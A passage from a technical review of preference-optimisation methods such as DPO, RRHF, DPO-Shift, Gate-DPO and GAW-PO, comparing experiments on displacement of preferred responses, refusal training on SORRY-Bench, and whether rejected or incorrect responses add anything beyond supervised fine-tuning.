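The derivation of the CHES score simplifies a lot by treating hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly, assuming very small steps, and setting many varying coefficients to 1. But the score did well in a direct test. Razin and colleagues ordered the UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, took five groups of 512 from different points in the order, and ran DPO on each group separately. Without exception, the higher a group's scores, the further the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group that probability rose.

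Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, both simpler measures, predicted displacement in this test. Edit distance counts how many changes turn one text into the other. Apparently, two responses can look quite different as text and still be too similar for the model to separate safely.

### Training on refusals that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic task. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, they sampled two responses from the model and used a judge model to label each as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other responses and used a reward model to break ties.

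After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The training data contained nothing meant to make the models more helpful, so a competing goal can't explain the result.

The response pairs caused the problem. Because the models already refused so often, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices didn't cause the problem. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

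This result is awkward for on-policy data, because the better a model already behaves, the more often both of its samples will be acceptable and the more similar they will be.

### Filtering pairs and adding an SFT term

The most direct repair is to remove the pairs causing the damage. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores made the refusal rate rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate drop again. Scoring takes one forward pass over the data. The main drawback is that the developer discards at least 85% of the pairs, which may be too expensive if people labelled them.

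Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs. A developer with reliable labels could probably get much of the benefit by dropping pairs whose responses have the same label, without computing embeddings. Better data also solved the problem. DPO on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a variety of models and had human labels, caused neither displacement nor a loss of refusals.

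Adding an SFT term on the preferred response directly counters the fall in that response's probability without changing the data. Other researchers had proposed this repair, so the refusal experiment tests it independently. The term prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. It adds almost no computation but can reduce quality elsewhere, as it did when Zhao, Winata and colleagues added one to length-averaged DPO.

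DPO-Positive, a 2024 method by Pal and colleagues, penalises the model only when a preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, whereas an SFT term keeps raising the response's probability however high it already is. DPO-Positive should therefore interfere less with runs that are going well, but it adds a penalty weight to tune and doesn't control which other responses become more or less likely. Razin and colleagues tested the plain SFT term, and Mouiche and Bahi left DPO-Positive out of their comparison, so neither group measured how much it helps.

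### Weakening the push on rejected responses

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. With $\rho$ for the log-ratio as before, DPO's gap becomes

$$\rho(y_w)-f\rho(y_l)=\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big]+(1-f)\rho(y_l).$$

The extra term is negative once the rejected response has fallen below its starting probability, and it becomes more negative as the response falls further, so the loss rises when both log-ratios fall by the same amount. In DPO's first worked pair, with log-ratios of −2 and −28, the gap stayed the same when both fell by another 100. With $f=0.95$, the same fall reduces the gap from 24.6 to 19.6.

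Yang and colleagues prove that, for a single update, pushing down the rejected response less than DPO does helps the preferred response if the inner product of the two responses' gradients is positive, which fits the result from Tajwar and colleagues. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The weaker push usually also leaves a smaller gap between the responses. With $f=1.05$, which pushes harder than DPO, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

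With $f=0.95$, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.475, compared with 18.996 for DPO. But at that setting, the models' own answers scored no better than DPO's on MT-Bench. Llama 3 8B scored 6.444 against 6.513 for DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.875 with both methods. The best scores across all 16 settings were 6.738 for Llama and 7.044 for Qwen, but only seven settings beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen. Because so many settings were tried, the best score is likely to overstate how good that setting is.

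DPO-Shift is easy to add and needs no extra computation, but it weakens every pair equally. Mouiche and Bahi propose Gate-DPO, which weakens the push only on rejected responses that are already improbable, where squeezing is worst. Their gate multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.92 when $s$ is 0.15, 0.50 when it is 0.10 and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Training treats $g$ as a constant, so the model can't lower the loss by manipulating the gate. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, to catch a response with a few very improbable tokens.

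As the gate closes, a fall in the rejected response's probability lowers the loss by less. The loss therefore stays higher for longer, which also makes training raise the preferred response's probability more strongly.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several repairs on the Pythia model from the start of this section. All values are changes in log-probability since SFT. Cal-DPO, a DPO variant, pulls the log-ratios towards a fixed target.

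| Method | Gap | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

This comparison independently tests every method except Gate-DPO, and DPO-Shift did poorly in it. Yang and colleagues tested DPO-Shift on different data and on models about 20 times as large, which may explain the conflicting results. SFT on both responses, which Ren and Sutherland proposed as a repair, slowed the fall in the probability of unrelated responses but didn't help the preferred ones. IPO and Cal-DPO did much better. Cal-DPO came close to Gate-DPO without a gate, so an older method already provided most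 of the improvement.

Gate-DPO raised the probability of preferred responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But ordinary DPO had done little damage in some of them. With ordinary DPO on LLaMA-7B, the preferred responses fell by only 0.06 on the Helpful and Harmless data and rose by 1.13 on UltraFeedback. A developer should check whether a run has a problem before adding a repair that needs its own threshold.

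It is much less certain that Gate-DPO improves the answers. Mouiche and Bahi had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare responses to 30 prompts. Methods with a gate beat the same methods without one in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. The consistency is encouraging, but all 32 comparisons used the same prompts, and a win rate from only 30 prompts can easily be off by nine points.

### Protecting useful tokens in rejected responses

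A rejected response may contain correct facts, sound arithmetic and useful formatting, but DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO both apply one factor to the whole response. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each rejected token its own weight. It compares the update that would make the token more likely with the updates that would make good answers more likely. If the two point in the same direction, penalising the token would probably harm good answers too, so the token gets a low weight.

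More exactly, the alignment score $a_t$ of token $t$ is the larger of two inner products. One compares the token's gradient with that of the preferred response in the same pair, and the other with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset. The weight is

$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{a_t}{\max_{k}|a_k|}\right),$$

where the maximum covers all tokens in the same rejected response. The weights depend on context. In one example, the prompt asked for a JSON array and no other text, and the marker that opened a code block got a high weight. In another, where the prompt had no such rule, the same marker got a low one.

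The fraction in the formula always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore weakens the penalty on every rejected token, including the most harmful, so it is important to test whether its effect depends on which tokens' penalties it weakens most or only on the weaker penalty overall.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO 41.02, but these scores aren't directly comparable because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times as high. When both used the higher rate, they performed similarly at larger values of DPO's $\beta$. Their results diverged at smaller values, which allow larger changes to the model. DPO performed best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02. At 0.002, the DPO-trained model had lost almost all its ability, while GAW-PO reached its best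 average of 47.82.

Two control runs at that setting separate the effect of choosing which tokens to down-weight from the effect of reducing the weight overall. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, GAW-PO's average, and the other gave each token a random weight.

| Rejected-token weights | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-aligned | 47.82 | 75.35 |
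| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Halving the penalty uniformly prevented the collapse, so much of GAW-PO's stability doesn't depend on choosing the right tokens. Choosing them still added 2.09 points to the average over uniform weights, and more than half of that gain came from HumanEval+. Uniform weights lowered the HumanEval+ score from the SFT model's 68.84. They also raised the overall average by almost six points from 39.86, so a developer who tracked only the average would have missed the damage to coding.

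Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a full training run, although later runs on the same data can reuse them. The results for GAW-PO come from its own developers, who tested it on one model and one dataset. Uniform weights need no computation, so they are the obvious thing to try first, with a separate check of coding performance.

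## Testing whether the rejected responses added anything

A model trained with RRHF or DPO often beats one trained with SFT, but the rejected responses are rarely the only difference between them. The better model may also have been trained to imitate better answers, trained for longer or tuned more carefully.

### A fair comparison

A fair test starts every run from the same model, with the same prompts and the same candidate responses to each prompt. At a minimum it needs these runs:

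| Run | What it copies or prefers | Effect on the worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on gold answers | The gold answer | No direct effect |
| SFT on the best samples | The best candidate | No direct effect |
| Rank loss | The best candidate | Lowers those that outscore better ones |
| DPO | The best candidate | Lowers them relative to the best |
| Rank loss or DPO, random labels | Depends on the shuffle | Lowers responses regardless of quality |

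Comparing the rank loss with SFT on the best samples comes closest to isolating the effect of the rejected responses. Both runs train the model to imitate the same response, and RRHF with a weight of zero on its rank loss is the same as SFT on the best samples. But with more than two candidates, the rank loss also raises the probability of some middle-ranked responses. An extra run that blocks the gradient on the worse response in each pair separates the effect of using that response for comparison from the effect of lowering its probability.

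Comparing DPO with SFT on the same preferred responses is also useful, but DPO adds a reference model and a fading weight as well as the rejected responses. A comparison of DPO with SFT on gold answers is much harder to interpret if DPO's preferred responses come from another source, because the positive data differ too. The gap between SFT on the preferred responses and SFT on the gold answers measures the effect of that difference.

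"SFT on the best samples" can mean two things. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as keeping the top-ranked response to each prompt. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, keep every response that ties for the highest reward, which usually means every correct one.

Training on random labels shows whether a gain depends on the labels at all. Shuffling the labels removes the information about quality but keeps the extra updates and the exposure to well-formatted answers. With RRHF, it is better to keep the SFT target unchanged and shuffle only the order used in the rank loss. Otherwise the model also learns to copy worse answers, and its results will be worse for that reason.

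Each run needs its own tuning. When Hiss and colleagues trained DPO on easy sums, accuracy on harder ones was 5.06% with $\beta$ at the common value of 0.1 and 13.56% with $\beta$ at 5. The untrained model scored 10.63%, so anyone who tried only 0.1 would have concluded that DPO does harm. (The best value was also the largest one tested, so a still larger one might have done better.)

Many of the differences are small, so several seeds and a reasonably large test set are necessary. An accuracy of 40% on 200 problems, with eight attempts at each, has a standard error of between 1.2 and 3.5 points, depending on how often the attempts at one problem agree. Testing two models on the same problems removes some of this noise from the difference between their accuracies.

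None of the experiments below includes every run in the table, but several include the pair that matters most.

### Removing the rank loss

Yuan and colleagues made this comparison in the original RRHF experiments, starting from Alpaca and sampling with ordinary beam search. Training with the full loss gave an average reward of −1.03. Without the rank loss, which leaves only SFT on the highest-reward response to each prompt, the reward was −1.14. Alpaca's reward before this training was −1.18, so SFT accounts for 0.04 of the improvement and the rank loss for the other 0.11.

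The difference is probably real, since three runs of a very similar version of RRHF gave results within 0.04 of each other. But it comes from one setting, and the reward model that scored the test replies had also ranked the training responses. The rank loss may therefore have taught the model more about which replies that reward model scores highly than about which replies are good. Yuan and colleagues call the rank loss necessary, but one comparison isn't enough to show that.

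The effect was much smaller when Hiss and colleagues tried score-weighted RRHF on long chains of additions and subtractions. They used problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved in at most a quarter of its attempts, and had the model judge its own solutions in pairs. A rank-loss weight of 0.01 raised accuracy by 1.1 points over a weight of zero, and weights of 0.5 or more lowered it. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by at most 1.5 points, at a weight of 0.1. The test set had 200 problems, too few to distinguish either gain from noise.

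The table shows how easily the wrong comparison could hide this. All versions trained on the same kind of hard problem.

| Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 30.19% | 73.00% |
| DPO, random correct and incorrect pairs | 29.56% | 60.50% |
| DPO, self-judged pairs | 34.94% | 62.00% |
| Score-weighted RRHF | 39.75% | 77.50% |
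| The same without its SFT term | 6.69% | 28.00% |
| The same without the cutoff at zero | 36.56% | 74.00% |

RRHF beats SFT on correct solutions by 9.6 points, but little of that gain seems to come from the rejected responses. If the rank loss adds only about one point, SFT on the judge's top choice alone must score almost 39%. The remaining gain of more than eight points presumably comes from which responses the model was trained to copy. That effect would be surprisingly large, because the model had solved these problems at most twice in eight attempts, so a judge had few correct solutions to choose from. The two SFT runs may also differ in some other way.

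Comparing DPO on random pairs with ordinary SFT is a cleaner test, since neither uses the judge. DPO was no better on a single attempt, and the share of problems it solved in eight attempts was 12.5 percentage points lower. Here the incorrect solutions seem to have reduced the range of problems the model could solve without making it more reliable.

The last row gives modest evidence for the zero margin. Without the cutoff, the loss keeps widening the gap between responses that are already in the right order, and this lowered both measures by about three points. However, removing the cutoff altogether is a more extreme change than adding a small margin.

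### Correct and incorrect solutions without a ranking

Wang, Li and colleagues ran a better-replicated comparison, with three seeds and four models. After SFT on reference solutions, they sampled six solutions to each question and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Best-sampled fine-tuning was SFT on the reference solutions plus the correct samples. Their two alignment losses also used the incorrect samples, one with the gradient blocked and the other with the boundary constraint. The table gives accuracy averaged over GSM8K, the algebra questions of AQUA and the commonsense questions of ECQA.

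| Model | SFT on references | Best-sampled fine-tuning | Gradient blocked | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 46.02% | 48.28% | 48.55% | 48.53% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.18% | 50.25% | 50.75% | 50.09% |
| LLaMA-13B | 49.57% | 51.80% | 51.70% | 51.93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.24% | 53.75% | 54.29% | 54.36% |

Copying correct samples gained an average of 2.0 points over SFT on the references alone. The alignment losses gained another 0.3 with the gradient blocked and 0.2 with the boundary. On the individual question sets, the standard deviation between seeds was often around one point, so these further gains could easily be due to chance.

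The gradient-blocked loss never lowers an incorrect solution directly, so even if its small lead is real, it isn't evidence for a negative gradient. The boundary loss does lower incorrect solutions, and it averaged 0.1 points less than the gradient-blocked one. In this experiment, then, nearly all of the benefit came from giving the model more correct solutions to copy. (Ordinary RRHF is missing from the table. On ranked GSM8K solutions, it fell far below SFT.)

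### When every response is correct

In their main experiments, Hiss and colleagues trained only on problems that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had solved in all eight samples, which left 2,302 questions in GSM8K. They ranked the solutions to each problem in four ways:

- by the pairwise verdicts of Qwen3-30B, a much stronger model;
- by the pairwise verdicts of the small model itself;
- by inverse entropy, which is high when the model's token predictions were concentrated on few options;
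- at random.

DPO used only the highest- and lowest-ranked of the eight solutions, while score-weighted RRHF used all eight. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt. The last column shows results after training on sums with fewer terms and digits than those in the test.

| Training | Ranking | GSM8K | Chain sums | Chain sums, easier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.83% | 10.63% | 10.63% |
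| SFT | – | 68.10% | 19.38% | 14.62% |
| DPO | Qwen3-30B | 75.52% | – | – |
| RRHF | Qwen3-30B | 70.29% | – | 19.69% |
| DPO | Inverse entropy | 71.17% | 16.28% | 13.91% |
| RRHF | Inverse entropy | 70.50% | 29.25% | 22.35% |
| DPO | Self-judged | 69.34% | 13.97% | 13.56% |
| RRHF | Self-judged | 55.43% | 21.16% | 18.75% |
| DPO | Random | 67.74% | – | – |
| RRHF | Random | 64.57% | – | – |

The random rows are valuable because few papers include them. On GSM8K, DPO with random labels scored the same as the base model, so the 7.7 points it gained with the strong judge must depend on the judge's rankings. RRHF with random labels is close to SFT on a random correct solution plus a meaningless rank loss, and it scored 3.5 points below SFT. Training on an arbitrary ranking apparently lowers the score even when all the responses are correct.

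The strong-judge results can't show whether the lower-ranked solutions contributed. The SFT run trained on correct solutions regardless of which was best, whereas DPO and RRHF trained the model to prefer or copy the judge's favourite. No run tested SFT on that favourite alone. On the hard sums, the equivalent run came within about a point of RRHF, and Pan and colleagues' finding that preferred responses matter more than rejected ones also suggests that such a run would do well here. The choice of solution may not explain everything, however, because DPO and RRHF shared the same favourite and still finished 5.2 points apart on GSM8K, so the form of the loss or its tuning must matter too.

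The order of the methods reversed on chain sums. RRHF beat both SFT and DPO with either available ranking, and it beat SFT by almost ten points with the inverse entropy ranking. DPO scored below SFT with both rankings. Hiss and colleagues suggest that RRHF suits the narrow range of possible outputs in arithmetic, while DPO's reference model helps with the freer reasoning in GSM8K. That is plausible, but DPO was not trained with the strong judge's ranking on chain sums.

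Training on a bad ranking can make a model worse. When the small model judged the responses itself on GSM8K, its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with those of the strong judge, Qwen3-30B, so it slightly tended to prefer the worse solution. With these rankings, RRHF fell 12.4 points below the base model. DPO didn't, perhaps because it used only one pair per question and barely learned to separate the two responses. Ranking by inverse entropy needed no judge and agreed much better with Qwen3-30B, with a correlation of 0.56.

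These gains may also be specific to base models. When Hiss and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment with the instruction-tuned version of the same model, DPO with the strong judge raised accuracy only from 84.32% to 84.44%, and inverse entropy lowered it to 82.13%. The base model probably learned in part from the rankings how to present a solution tidily, which the instruction-tuned model had already learned. The share of GSM8K problems that the base model solved at least once in eight attempts stayed between 92.6% and 94.9% in every run, so the training mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

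### Training on wrong answers alone

If rejected responses are useful by themselves, a model should be able to improve without being trained to copy any response. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. During training, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a checker marked each solution correct or incorrect. One run trained only on the correct solutions, raising their probability, and another trained only on the incorrect ones, lowering theirs. Runs with PPO and GRPO used both kinds of solution.

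Their measure was pass@$k$, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem with $c$ correct solutions among $n$ samples, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of eight sampled solutions are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, and a high pass@$k$ at large $k$ means its attempts cover many different approaches.

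Lowering the probability of incorrect solutions gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a pass@1 close to that of PPO and GRPO, and generally a higher pass@256. Raising only the probability of correct solutions also improved pass@1, but with more than eight attempts the model solved fewer problems than before training. The second model, Qwen3-4B, ran with its long reasoning mode off. On the MATH test, it reached 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64 after training on incorrect solutions alone, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% after GRPO. Training on correct solutions alone did not improve it. With reasoning mode on, the untrained model already scored 94.5% and 97.8%, so training on incorrect solutions had recovered an ability the model already had.

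Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. By Zhu, Xia and colleagues' definitions, the run that raises correct answers minimises $-P$ and the run that lowers wrong ones minimises $1-P$, and these have the same gradient. In the blue-sky example, averaged over what the model would sample, both methods change the logits by +0.06 for the gold answer, +0.18 for the other correct answer, −0.20 for the fluent wrong answer and −0.04 for the nonsense.

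The two runs can differ only because real training estimates this average from a few samples and takes several steps on each batch. Errors in the estimate probably grow when the model trains on correct answers and shrink when it trains on wrong ones. If the model happens to sample one correct solution more often than another, training makes that solution still more likely to be sampled and the alternatives less likely. Training on a wrong solution makes it less likely to be sampled again, so later updates lower it less. This fits the entropy of the model's predictions, which dropped quickly with correct answers alone and stayed close to its starting level with wrong answers alone.

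The equivalence requires fresh samples from the current model and a reliable checker. RRHF and DPO usually train on a fixed set of responses, some from other sources, and lowering the probability of the rejected ones does little to determine which answers the model gives instead. So these results don't show that a fixed set of bad answers could replace good ones.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, controlled the number of wrong answers used in training on multiple-choice questions, with a model that scores options by a likelihood ratio. During one critical phase of training, each wrong answer improved accuracy much more than each correct answer did under SFT. Plausible near misses had the greatest influence, and training on correct answers alone didn't make them much less likely. However, these results only cover choosing between options, and a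 model can get better at that without writing better answers.

### Training on correct answers alone

Xiong and colleagues asked how much reinforcement learning loses if it discards every incorrect solution. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four fresh samples per prompt, and tuned each method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

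| Method | Incorrect solutions | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Lowered | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Lowered | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Lowered if the prompt also has a correct one | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| PPO | Lowered | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Iterative DPO | Lowered | 48.8% | – |

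RAFT is best-sampled fine-tuning, repeated with new samples as the model changes. RAFT++ adds two standard corrections from reinforcement learning. One reweights tokens whose probability has changed since the model sampled them, and the other, called clipping, limits how much a single batch can change the model. These corrections raised scores by 3.8 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. GRPO, which also trains on incorrect solutions, scored only 0.2 and 0.8 points higher than RAFT++. Better handling of the correct solutions can therefore provide most of GRPO's lead over plain RAFT, so comparing only those two methods would have overstated the benefit of the incorrect solutions.

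Reinforce is the closest match to RAFT++, since its loss has the same corrections but also lowers the probability of every incorrect solution. It did worse on both models. Xiong and colleagues trace the harm to prompts on which all four samples were wrong. These prompts don't harm GRPO because no response is above or below the average when all the rewards are equal. Reinforce-Rej drops prompts on which the samples are all wrong or all correct, and it performed as well as GRPO. The equivalence above suggests why all-wrong prompts do harm. If the model almost never solves a problem, the average gradient is close to zero, and lowering the probability of four arbitrary failures adds mostly noise.

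The iterative DPO row is weak evidence against training on rejected responses. That method's implementation came from a different codebase, so more than the loss may have changed.

Xiong and colleagues' results and those of Zhu, Xia and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. When a checker marks fresh samples, the correct and incorrect ones carry much the same information, so training on either set alone can produce most of the gain. Xiong and colleagues also measured average accuracy, which doesn't capture a loss of variety across many attempts. They did see entropy fall rapidly under RAFT, which learned faster than GRPO at first but was later overtaken.

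### Teaching the model about its errors through SFT

A rejected response can be useful without a loss that lowers its probability. Incorrect solutions contain a good deal of sound reasoning, and *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) shows that training a model to imitate them can help. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers, and separately on 19,000 correct solutions to the same prompts. Training on the wrong solutions produced large gains, although the results were 5–10% below those from the correct ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues in which training directly on incorrect reasoning improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. It also lists several methods that use a stronger model to correct or rewrite failed solutions, then use the results as ordinary SFT data.

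Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, used this last idea to give a model information about its errors without training it to lower their probability. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers questions about images. For each image, GPT-4 compared a gold description with the model's own flawed one, looked for mistakes from a long list of error types, and wrote questions and correct answers about the mistakes it found. The researchers then used plain SFT to train the model on the gold descriptions and the new questions and answers. They call the method negative supervised fine-tuning, or nSFT.

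For a simpler dataset of book covers, a program could add the questions without GPT-4. If the model had called a travel book a recipe book, the program added one question asking whether it was a travel book, with the answer yes, and another asking whether it was a recipe book, with the answer no. The table shows the total change across three benchmarks in each group, after training on 10,000 images.

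| Training | Descriptions: question answering | Descriptions: hallucination | Book covers: question answering | Book covers: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on gold answers | −1.8 | +5.1 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| DPO, gold over own answer | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| nSFT | +2.3 | +11.8 | +1.4 | +8.9 |

(Hallucination here means describing things that aren't in the image, and a positive number is an improvement.)

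Two more elaborate DPO methods mostly did better than the simple one, although one of them gained less on question answering after training on descriptions. Both still scored lower than nSFT on all four totals. The model could therefore learn from its mistakes without a loss that targeted its wrong answers. The book-cover experiment is the more convincing half of the evidence, because all the extra information in it came from comparing the wrong answer with the gold one.

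For descriptions, GPT-4 added its own knowledge. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues removed the list of error types from its instructions, most of the gain disappeared on three of four benchmarks. The extra questions also gave nSFT more training text per image than SFT or DPO had. Having GPT-4 write the same number of questions without seeing the model's answer would show how much the errors themselves contributed.

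They also tested how much of DPO's lead over SFT came from its reference model. Using 5,000 captioned images, they ran ordinary SFT on gold answers with an added penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty raised SFT's scores on the three benchmarks from 63.6, 56.6 and 67.3 to 64.2, 57.8 and 67.7, while DPO scored 65.0, 58.1 and 68.0. It closed about 60% of the gap without any rejected responses, so comparing DPO with unpenalised SFT overstates what the rejected responses add.

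Lowering the probability of wrong answers may still have an effect that nSFT doesn't. When GPT-4 rated the accuracy of answers about held-out images from the description dataset, the ten best answers averaged 9.62 out of 10 with nSFT and 9.38 with the simple form of DPO. The ten worst averaged 2.30 with nSFT and 2.68 with DPO. On the other two datasets, the same DPO method's worst answers scored higher than nSFT's in one case and lower in the other. Zhu, Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly removes a model's worst answers while SFT improves its best ones, but ten answers at each end are too few to establish this.
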